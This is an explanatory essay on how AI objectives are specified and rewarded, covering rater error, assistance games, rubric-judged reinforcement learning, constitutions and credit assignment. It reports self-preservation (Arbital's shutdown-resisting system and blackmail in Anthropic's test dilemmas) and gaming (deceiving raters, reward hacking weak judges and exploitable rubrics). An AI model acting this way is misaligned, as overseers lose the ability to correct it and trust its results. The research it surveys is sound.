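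Consistent errors do more damage. Suppose raters who speak little Spanish compare a confident but wrong explanation of the subjunctive with a hesitant correct one, and 60% prefer the wrong one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the wrong explanation a score about 0.4 higher. A million more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise. *B-Pref* (2021) warns that learning can go wrong in this way when the model does not account for how raters err.

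Raters' approval is therefore a proxy reward, and training can push a model to exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF can encourage deception, because an answer that fools the rater scores as well as one that deserves approval. They argue that an assistance game removes this incentive, since the assistant's reward depends on what the person wants rather than on what she thinks she got.

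That is true of the mathematical game, but somebody has to compute the reward during training. In Minecraft, the software could check every block against the plan of the house, but there is no such plan for ease at a dinner table in Seville. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing a large collection of task descriptions. One model would play a user with one of these tasks, and another would judge the result using the task's description. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, but the judge or the description could still be wrong.

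### Deference that runs out

Another objection applies even if the agent learns well. In the example of the practice call, the assistant stopped asking once it was sure enough. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* extends this to an advanced AI system whose designers rely on its uncertainty to keep it under control. Once the system has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to let them correct it.

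In Arbital's example, the system thinks one of three objectives is right and is pursuing the first. It sees its operators heading for the off switch and concludes that the first must be wrong. Suppose a compromise between the other two would be worth 40, while the operators, who know which is right, would achieve 60 without the system. Of these two options, it should let them switch it off. But it could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows the right objective, and pursue that. If this would be worth 100, the system will resist. It can work this out in advance, so it may resist while it is still uncertain.

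According to Arbital, if designers gave the system doubts that no evidence could settle, the system would have nothing to learn by deferring and would act on the average of the remaining possibilities as if that were a fixed goal.

Defenders of Russell's approach answer that an agent that has learned what people want no longer needs their corrections. This is reasonable if the truth was among the possibilities the agent started with and its model of human error was roughly right. Otherwise, the agent can become confident in the wrong answer and stop deferring when people most need to step in. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want the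 paperclips.

Recent theory has mostly narrowed the conditions under which uncertainty keeps a machine deferential. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats a caveat from the original work on the off-switch game, that a machine able to get the same information elsewhere may disable the switch, learn, and only then decide. The paper also conjectures that real systems usually treat their goals as settled. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result that a machine with the right objective may still resist being switched off if it knows something that the person doesn't.

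Another response is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of separate objectives that is enough to make an agent accept correction in a version of the off-switch game. As *The Oversight Game* describes it, the agent ranks these objectives in strict order, so no amount of success on a lower one can make up for failing a higher one. The agent can then be certain of its goals and still allow people to stop it. But designers have to specify the top-ranked objectives correctly themselves, which Russell wanted to spare them.

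### Finding a person's wishes in the agent's own terms

An agent must be able to represent what someone wants before it can learn what that is. This was easy for the Minecraft assistant, because both the house and its guess about the house consisted of a type of block for each position in a grid. An agent that builds its own model of the world from camera images has no ready-made entry for what a person wants, and perhaps none for the person. Its designers would have to find the patterns in the model that represent these things, or trust the agent to settle on them.

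The lava robot shows how this can fail even in a small world. Its possible rewards were weighted sums of the features it could detect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if it had detected terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of those amounts would have matched the true reward. In that case, more evidence about the designer would not have helped the robot infer that reward.

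Language models make the problem easier, since REVOIR can write down the guess that a Spanish learner wants to chat comfortably with her in-laws. It still has to recognise whether a given lesson brings her closer to that goal, which is much harder than checking a recipe for dairy milk. The standard assistance game also assumes that the person's objective stays fixed, but six months of lessons may change what the learner wants.

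## The view that the objective should be written down and judged by a model

People mostly tell one another what they want in words, and language models now understand words well enough for developers to tell them what they want in the same way. On this view, developers describe good behaviour in ordinary language, and a capable model scores the agent against that description. Nobody has to turn the goal "at ease at a dinner table in Seville" into a formula, or infer it from what a learner does on the train.

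Some of these descriptions are *rubrics*, which list what a good answer to one question should contain. Others are constitutions or specifications, which describe how a model should behave in general. Rubrics are easier to test because they can serve directly as reward functions.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a procedure for questions that have no single correct answer. With an audit of the kind later researchers carried out, it runs as follows:

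1. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a good reference answer. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. Another model, the *judge*, reads each answer and marks every criterion 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.
4. A formula combines the marks c into a reward between 0 and 1, using a weight w for each criterion: r = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ).
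5. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.
6. People, or a stronger judge that took no part in the training, mark a sample of answers to see whether quality has risen along with the score.

A verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion, such as whether the final answer is correct. With more criteria, 16 imperfect answers will usually get different scores, so training can favour the better ones even if none is good. Rubrics can also help where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when it reaches the right answer.

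### Two lessons with the same score

Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A rubric with those weights could be used to score two lessons for the woman with in-laws in Seville. In the first, she chats haltingly about her family for half an hour and nobody corrects her. In the second, the assistant explains the past tense, corrects her written exercises and teaches her a local expression, but she says nothing aloud.

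| Criterion | Weight | Conversation | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| She speaks without a script for ten minutes | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| The assistant corrects her past-tense mistakes | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| She learns an expression people use in Seville | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant teaches nothing incorrect | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total, out of 2.9 | | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both lessons score 0.66, so training encourages them equally, although only one closely resembles a family dinner. Raising the weight on speaking to 1.5 would change their scores to 0.71 and 0.56. That weight would suit her but would be wrong for a student with a written exam in the morning.

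Alternatively, the judge can be shown the whole rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10. A good judge might give a low mark to a lesson without any speaking because it does not meet this learner's main need, but nobody can check afterwards how the judge weighed the criteria.

### What training on rubrics has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with each way of combining the marks, and the overall mark worked better. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, the model trained with the overall mark scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. Using the same generic criteria for every question worked less well than writing criteria for each one.

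A further experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. A model trained on unguided marks scored 23.9%. Letting the judge compare each answer with a reference raised the score to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference raised it to 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference raised it to 35.9%, slightly above the 34.8% for rubrics written by people. So the reference answers, which came from experts or stronger models, accounted for much of the improvement.

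One weakness of the HealthBench results is that GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, was the judge in both training and testing. A model that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading would have looked better than it was. The multiple-choice gain is harder to explain that way.

Later results are stronger. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports that rubric training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench by 32.7 points, to 39.0, and its score on GPQA-Diamond by 17.4 points. Two medical experts rated 99.3% of the paper's criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of criteria generated by a single model.

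### How often judges are wrong

When criteria are concrete, a good model judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), three attorneys and several candidate judges marked 341 criteria across 45 answers to legal questions. Measured against the attorneys' majority verdict, the chosen judge, GPT-5.4, had a false-positive rate of 5.6% and a false-negative rate of 7.0%. It agreed with the majority at least as well as the individual attorneys did. In *LexRubric* (2026), a different judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of criteria.

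Model judges do worse on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares five model judges with three people on the same questions about culture. The judges' agreement with people was 88% of people's agreement with each other on how well an answer did its task, but only 58% and 66% on two more subjective rubrics.

How well a judge agrees with people also depends on which people. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that both experts and paid crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The crowdworkers weren't simply careless, since their combined ratings were reliable, and using a judge 64 times larger did not close the gap.

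Even a low error rate can matter once a model trains against the judge. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a bad answer one time in 20. Among 16 bad answers to the same question, at least one will get undeserved credit 56% of the time, and training will favour it. If the errors are random, they favour different things each time and largely cancel out. If the judge is regularly taken in by a confident tone, they add up. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts this as a formula:

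judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking, on this definition, is training that increases the bias term instead of the quality.

### Training against a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from such mistakes. They trained the same kind of small model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that took no part in the training audited the results. On medical answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

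Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the credit the model had newly begun to receive was rejected by all three auditors. With the weak judge, the rejected share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% by the end of training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They passed answers that met only half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for claims the answer had only implied, or accepted answers that were just on the right topic. A judge like this might pass the Spanish assistant on "speaks without a script for ten minutes" after the learner had read a dialogue aloud.

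*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on medical questions from outside the training set. The training judge's score kept climbing, to 72%. The score from a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, peaked at 31% around step 240 and averaged 28% over the last third of the run. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would not make one score fall while the other rose.

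As a simple remedy, they left out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single shortcut would always earn reward. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell 16 to 18 points from its peak, instead of 21.5. This helped, but the model still got worse for most of the run.

### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

A more accurate judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the auditors to compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. Using the medical rubrics, the auditors preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, but without a rubric they preferred the original model on 78.4%.

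The trained model's answers were more complete, but on a seven-point scale they scored 0.85 points lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. This is probably because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The researchers did not retrain the model on better-balanced rubrics, so the cause isn't certain. The auditors who preferred the original were also models, and may have shared blind spots.

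A model that writes a rubric can build the error into it from the start. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) gave eleven models questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid outcomes, though the evidence gave no such probability and included no trials of whether the drug prevents infection. A model-written rubric offered full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as though the lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining the lack of evidence scored 36.

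Across 150 such questions, exploitative answers succeeded against 8% of the best model's rubrics and 26% of the worst model's. These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only that model, the rate for one set of 45 rubrics rose from 33% to 76%. On those 45 questions, which they had chosen for their difficulty, rubrics that stated which claims the evidence allowed were never exploited, but someone had to work out what an honest answer would be before writing them.

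One response is to look for ways to exploit a rubric before using it. *RubricArmor* (2026) simulates a model trying to exploit the rubric and repairs the weaknesses this reveals. Updating a rubric during training, by contrast, addresses only tricks the model has already learned. RubricArmor's repairs cannot cover tricks that the simulation doesn't try.

### Constitutions and the Model Spec

An agent that works alone for hours will meet situations for which nobody has written a rubric. Some developers therefore also write a general account of how their models should behave. Anthropic's *constitution* sets out how its model Claude should act and why. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

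OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also dropped much of its detailed style guidance and added a section on using conversations and memories to work out what a person wants.

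Suppose the Spanish learner, who mentioned last week that she dreads the dinner in Seville, asks for another vocabulary drill. A literal assistant gives her the drill. Under the revised Spec, an assistant should also consider her earlier remark, perhaps by offering to practise the words in a conversation, while leaving the choice to her. This is close to what Russell wants from a machine, except that developers write down the general aim and the model works out the details.

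General values leave hard cases open, though. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show what OpenAI wants when its values conflict. A document also doesn't change a model's behaviour by itself. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version of the spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

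### Teaching a model the reasons

The most detailed public evidence on turning such a document into behaviour comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with older Claude models and a set of fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, and the model has the means to blackmail him. The model they started from misbehaved 22% of the time across three kinds of dilemma.

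The obvious remedy, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

A different kind of example did as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, so nearly all the benefit depended on a model interpreting the written text. That interpretation produced examples for the model to imitate, rather than a reward.

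Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on dilemmas resembling the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Kutasov and colleagues add that teaching a model principles would not stop it from learning to hack rewards in training tasks that encourage hacking. The rewards themselves would have to be consistent with the constitution.

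Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on two classes of Claude model, Sonnet and Haiku, and they do not know whether even the methods that carried over well will keep working as models become more capable. They also acknowledge that their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

If developers could state any objective in words and train on a judge's verdicts, models should do well at work that can't be checked automatically. The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on such tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Its staff graded the results by hand, to the standard they expect of employees.

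Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The six included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On Epoch's tasks, however, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

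One plausible explanation is that training works best where success is easy to check. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Judging a research plan takes much longer than checking a sum, and two experts may disagree about its quality.

The test can't show that this is the cause. Epoch compared finished models and did not vary their training. Its tasks also differ from benchmarks in other ways. They require a model to gather context and use a range of tools, and a model might fail because it lacks background knowledge that every employee has. A better test would train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare them on the same work. Whatever the cause, the gap is closing quickly. The leading models in October had averaged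 only 65%.

### Has the problem only moved into the judge?

Critics of this approach can say that it moves the specification problem without solving it. "Teach her well" is easy to write because it leaves the judge to decide what good teaching is. The judge's standard for good teaching comes from its training and is harder to inspect than a formula. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem when a model is the judge.

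Defenders reply that a judge that applies a rule according to its intention leaves a much smaller gap than one that applies it literally. Such a judge would not count reading a dialogue aloud as the kind of speaking the learner needs. Mahmoud and colleagues' results partly support this. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on medical questions, and from 1.65 to 0.31 on science. Their auditors could also detect declines in answer quality that the rubric missed, so developers might do better to let a capable judge consider more than the listed criteria.

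That would be reasonable to try, but it has not yet been shown to work. Mahmoud and colleagues used the judgements made without a rubric only to audit the finished model. If those judgements had been used as the reward, training would also have encouraged the model to find their weaknesses. The results also come from small models and mostly inexpensive judges, so they show more about how such training fails than about how often it fails at the largest companies.

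Better understanding of intent also doesn't solve the problem Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Even if a judge has exactly the right account of why the learner wants Spanish, it could be wrong about whether tonight's lesson will help, because it marks the lesson months before the learner hears a joke at the table in Seville.

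## Can one verdict at the end of a long task teach enough?

Judging an agent only by the outcome avoids deciding in advance which steps are good, but the agent then has to learn about everything it did from a single pass or fail. An agent that starts from scratch can rarely learn this way because it almost never passes. A pretrained language model can already solve some problems of many kinds, so some of its final answers will pass and it can learn from the verdicts.

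In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that a model can learn a lot from rewards based only on its finished responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which was trained on mathematics, programming and logic problems without first being trained to imitate worked solutions. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had set out its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

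### Sixteen attempts at the same problem

DeepSeek used an algorithm called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods such as PPO train a value function alongside the policy, and for a language model this usually means a second network of about the same size. GRPO does without one by comparing the model's attempts with each other. For R1-Zero, each training step went as follows:

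1. The model writes 16 complete attempts at each of 32 problems.
2. An automatic check gives each attempt a reward r. In the simplest case, this is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each problem, the training program works out the average and the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. It then gives each attempt an *advantage*, A = (r − average) / standard deviation.
4. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) more likely if it belongs to an attempt with a positive advantage, and less likely if the advantage is negative.
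5. The revised model attempts the next 32 problems.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is 3.87, because a rarer success is more standard deviations above the average. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

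*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives p^G + (1 − p)^G as the chance that all G attempts at a problem get the same result, where p is the model's probability of solving it on each attempt. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance is 98%. The formula also covers problems that are too easy, because the model learns no more from 16 correct attempts than from 16 wrong ones.

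This happens often in practice. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups provided no signal at the worst point of training. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), models performed worse when a larger share of problems had no correct attempt, with a correlation of −0.86. But weaker models fail on more problems anyway, so the correlation doesn't show how much the missing signal held them back.

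Choosing problems of suitable difficulty wastes fewer attempts, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves. For these, *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a worked solution and lets it finish. Ordinary GRPO found a correct answer within 16 tries for only about 35% of the paper's hard problems, and the partial solutions made many of the rest learnable. This is a reverse curriculum for text, and it only works if someone has already solved the problem.

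GRPO also relies on restarting the same task from the same point, which the Spanish assistant cannot do. A company could compare 16 different learners, but they would differ in talent and free time as well as in the lessons they received.

### How many bits a verdict can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a pass or fail can teach. One *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If the success rate is p, the average information in one verdict is

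H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A learner that sees the right answer gets more information than one that sees only a verdict. If there is only one right answer and the learner gave it probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with no signal | Bits from a verdict | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
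| 1% | 85% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.011 | 10 |

A verdict and seeing the correct answer are equally informative when the learner succeeds 50% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, seeing the answer provides almost 900 times as much information as a verdict, because the learner already expects to be wrong.

### Ord's estimate of a millionth

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, used this kind of reasoning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) to argue that reinforcement learning on long tasks is extremely inefficient. He compares it with pretraining, which gives the model the right answer after every token. He estimates that each token provides up to 16 bits of information early in pretraining and about 3 bits for most of it.

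A model working on a competition problem may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a verdict that carries at most one bit of information. Ord guesses that a model writes around a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. If so, reinforcement learning on such tasks would provide roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining does for the same amount of computation.

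Ord expects reinforcement learning with one verdict at the end of a long task to produce deep skill in the areas developers train for and little improvement elsewhere. He cites DeepMind's game-playing agents, which became superhuman at single Atari games, although training on one game usually interfered with learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers everything from Ming dynasty politics to fashion advice, so models repeatedly gained abilities that nobody had aimed for. Ord thinks this will happen less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

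He also admits that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may not learn from all the information available. Partial marks could increase the information in each verdict. Some information is also more useful than other information, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment is much less useful than knowing whether a program works.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out that Ord's one bit per attempt assumes that the model succeeds half the time. A model that is bad at a task gets far less information from each attempt. Patel also argues that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of pretraining, so going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 would take about as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Measured in pretraining, most of the progress toward competence happens while verdicts carry almost no information, and reinforcement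 learning becomes efficient only near the end.

### Millidge's reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, initially accepted this reasoning and was puzzled that reinforcement learning worked so well anyway, sometimes producing large gains within ten training steps. R1-Zero illustrates the puzzle. Its 10,400 training steps involved about 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on its answers contained at most 5.3 million bits, or two-thirds of a megabyte.

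In July 2026 Millidge proposed that a verdict can teach a model despite providing very little information, because all of that information concerns success at the task. Pretraining provides far more, but most of it is about predicting the next token, which often has little to do with solving the problem. On this account, the model already knows the language and the mathematics from pretraining, so a small change in the right direction is enough. Millidge also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal at every token, yet tends to work less well than reinforcement learning.

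GRPO reinforces every part of a successful attempt, so when a correct answer follows two pages of false starts, it reinforces the false starts too. As in the corridor of doors, it takes many attempts to distinguish the useful choices from the rest.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how few parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) they could train and still improve a model's reasoning. They froze a model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new ones, which together take up 26 bytes. With GRPO, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. With 120 parameters, GRPO reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

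This is good evidence for Millidge's account, though the 15-point gain may be somewhat inflated. In another comparison in the paper, the same untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K, so some of the gain may come from differences in prompting or answer format. In a separate run on harder problems, training 13 parameters raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model, which reached 55.2%. Morris and colleagues add that the pretraining data for this family of models may have included similar problems.

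These results don't refute Ord's prediction of narrow gains, because all the tests were in mathematics. A 26-byte change can bring out an ability a model nearly had, but it is too small to store a new language.

### A weak model and a hard task

Ord, Patel and Millidge disagree about how much to expect from reinforcement learning on a strong model, but they agree that a weak model does not learn a hard task from reward alone. It learns almost nothing from verdicts while it keeps failing, so pretraining must first make it good enough to succeed sometimes. Millidge thinks this explains why developers now put so much effort into a further stage of training on examples that resemble the tasks they will later reward.

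How often a model has to succeed in order to learn depends partly on the algorithm. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, trained an image classifier by telling it only whether each guess was right. With 1,000 categories, a random guess was right about once in 1,000 tries. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no real progress, even with 1,024 guesses per image.

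Tajwar and colleagues then divided each update by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, this can make the average update up to about 1,000 times larger, which gives rare successes much more weight. With 1,024 guesses, the new method learned almost as well as a classifier that saw the correct labels. Some of the difficulty at low success rates therefore comes from how algorithms weight successes rather than from a lack of information. GRPO already makes a smaller correction of this kind when it divides by the standard deviation.

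But the new method still learns nothing when every guess is wrong. If each guess has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, a batch of 1,024 guesses contains a success 64% of the time. If the task required two such guesses in a row, the success rate would be one in a million, and only about one batch in 1,000 would contain a success. Long tasks are usually closer to this case than to labelling a picture, because they require several correct choices.

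### Dividing the credit

Even when some attempts succeed, GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit. If an agent finds an answer after 40 searches, 12 of them useless, each useless search gets as much credit as the one that found the right document. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, found that researchers repeatedly respond to this problem by creating signals for individual steps.

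Several methods can credit individual steps without having people mark each one. *GraphHCA* (2026) compares the chance of success before and after a step. If opening a document raises it from 20% to 60%, the ratio is 3 and the step deserves credit. *VICT* (2026) uses the parts of the final check, and gives an action extra credit only if it can trace a particular part of the result to that action.

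GiGPO, a method from 2025, finds situations that an agent reached in several attempts but where it made different choices. It compares how those attempts turned out and credits the choices accordingly. This helped considerably on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. But *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that the comparisons often rest on very few attempts.

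In one example, eight attempts reach the same situation. Seven choose action A, and six of those succeed. One chooses action B and also succeeds. B's success rate is therefore 100% and A's is 86%, so step-level credit favours B because of one lucky attempt. The problem gets worse as training goes on, because a better agent usually makes the same choice and tries the others only occasionally. The share of repeated situations with this kind of uneven evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training.

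The proposed remedy, ECPO, pulls the estimate for a rarely tried action towards the average. It also measures how much of the variation in results lies between the actions. In the example this is only about 2%, since nearly all the variation is among the seven attempts that chose A. ECPO's main formula therefore gives the comparison almost no weight, and the agent relies on the final verdict instead.

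*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which blends the two kinds of credit differently at each step. It relies more on the step comparison when the model gave its own response an unusually low probability, and more on the final verdict at more routine steps. The idea is that the model's choice is more likely to matter when the model is uncertain.

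These are the success rates for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The first two rows are earlier results as quoted in the GACA paper.

| Method | Credit for a step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Same for the whole attempt | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| GiGPO | Adds comparisons from repeated situations | 86.7% | 67.4% |
| ECPO | Discounts comparisons with weak evidence | 92.7% | 71.9% |
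| GACA | Changes the blend at each step | 96.9% | 81.0% |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the papers used different training set-ups. GACA's ALFWorld score is also the peak of a single training run, although that run still scored 96.1% at the end. The tests within each paper are more informative. On ALFWorld, GACA scored 85.9% with final verdicts alone, 84.6% with step comparisons alone, and 93.1% with the best fixed blend of the two. Shuffling GACA's per-step blends within each attempt lowered success to 88.5%, so it matters which steps get which blend. ECPO's advantage over GiGPO shrank with a larger model, from 5.2 points to 1.1 on ALFWorld and from 7.3 to 2.3 on WebShop.

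### Letting the agent say which steps mattered

Two attempts at a search on the open web rarely reach exactly the same situation. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the summaries that long-running agents already write when the record of their work gets too long. Its agent must also cite the earlier steps that supplied important evidence.

An agent could cite everything, so the training program checks its citations against the other attempts at the same question. It treats two searches as the same step if they return largely the same documents. If at least two successful attempts cite a step and no failed attempt does, the step gets extra credit. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, it gets a larger penalty. A step that both kinds of attempt cite gets no extra credit.

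The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent has to combine facts from several documents. A model with 32 billion parameters answered 10.8% of the questions before training, 33.3% after GRPO and 47.0% after Self-Credit. But the GRPO agent did not write summaries, which by themselves help on long tasks. An agent trained with summaries but equal credit for every step scored 36.9%, so the better division of credit probably accounts for about 10 points. The best rival method scored 41.4%. The test had only 83 questions, so Self-Credit led that method by fewer than five, though the scores are averages over three training runs.

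Removing the extra penalty for repeated failures reduced the score to 34.9%. A smaller model trained without the penalty scored 26.5%, slightly below the 27.7% it reached with plain GRPO. Yin and colleagues observed that this model searched too much and failed to settle on an answer, probably because it had learned to collect the bonus for useful-looking steps.

Self-Credit multiplies the advantage from the final verdict, so it still provides no training signal when all the attempts fail. *TRCA* (2026) provides some signal in that case by having each step judged separately, but this brings back the problem of a judge's mistakes. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1-Zero for this reason, having found that using them in large-scale training led to reward hacking.

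*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead makes success more common, using a reverse curriculum that follows a recorded successful attempt. Later, the agent practises from situations it has reached itself. With only final verdicts, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 90.1% on ALFWorld and 80.2% on WebShop, but the method needs a successful recording for each training task.

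### What this means for learning without human data

Pretraining on human text makes these systems succeed often enough for verdicts to be informative, and recorded human solutions help with tasks that are still too hard. A company such as Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to use neither, has to replace both.

AlphaZero learned without human games, but it didn't rely solely on the verdict at the end of each game. Self-play supplied an evenly matched opponent, and search gave the network a training target at every position. To look ahead, the search needed exact rules, which conversations and laboratory experiments don't provide.

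An agent without human data could still learn a great deal by predicting what it will observe next. Like pretraining, this provides information at every step, and Silver and Sutton expect their agents to build world models this way. The arguments of Ord and Patel therefore count much more against learning from reward alone than against learning from experience. The usefulness of the predictions would depend on the agent's environment, since the agent could become excellent at predicting things that have little to do with the tasks people care about.

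### Results that would settle more of the dispute

Researchers could test Ord's expectation of narrow gains by giving copies of one pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming. If the copies with more training also became much better at unrelated work, such as teaching or legal drafting, his expectation would be wrong. Epoch AI's results on its own work fit his view but cannot settle the question.

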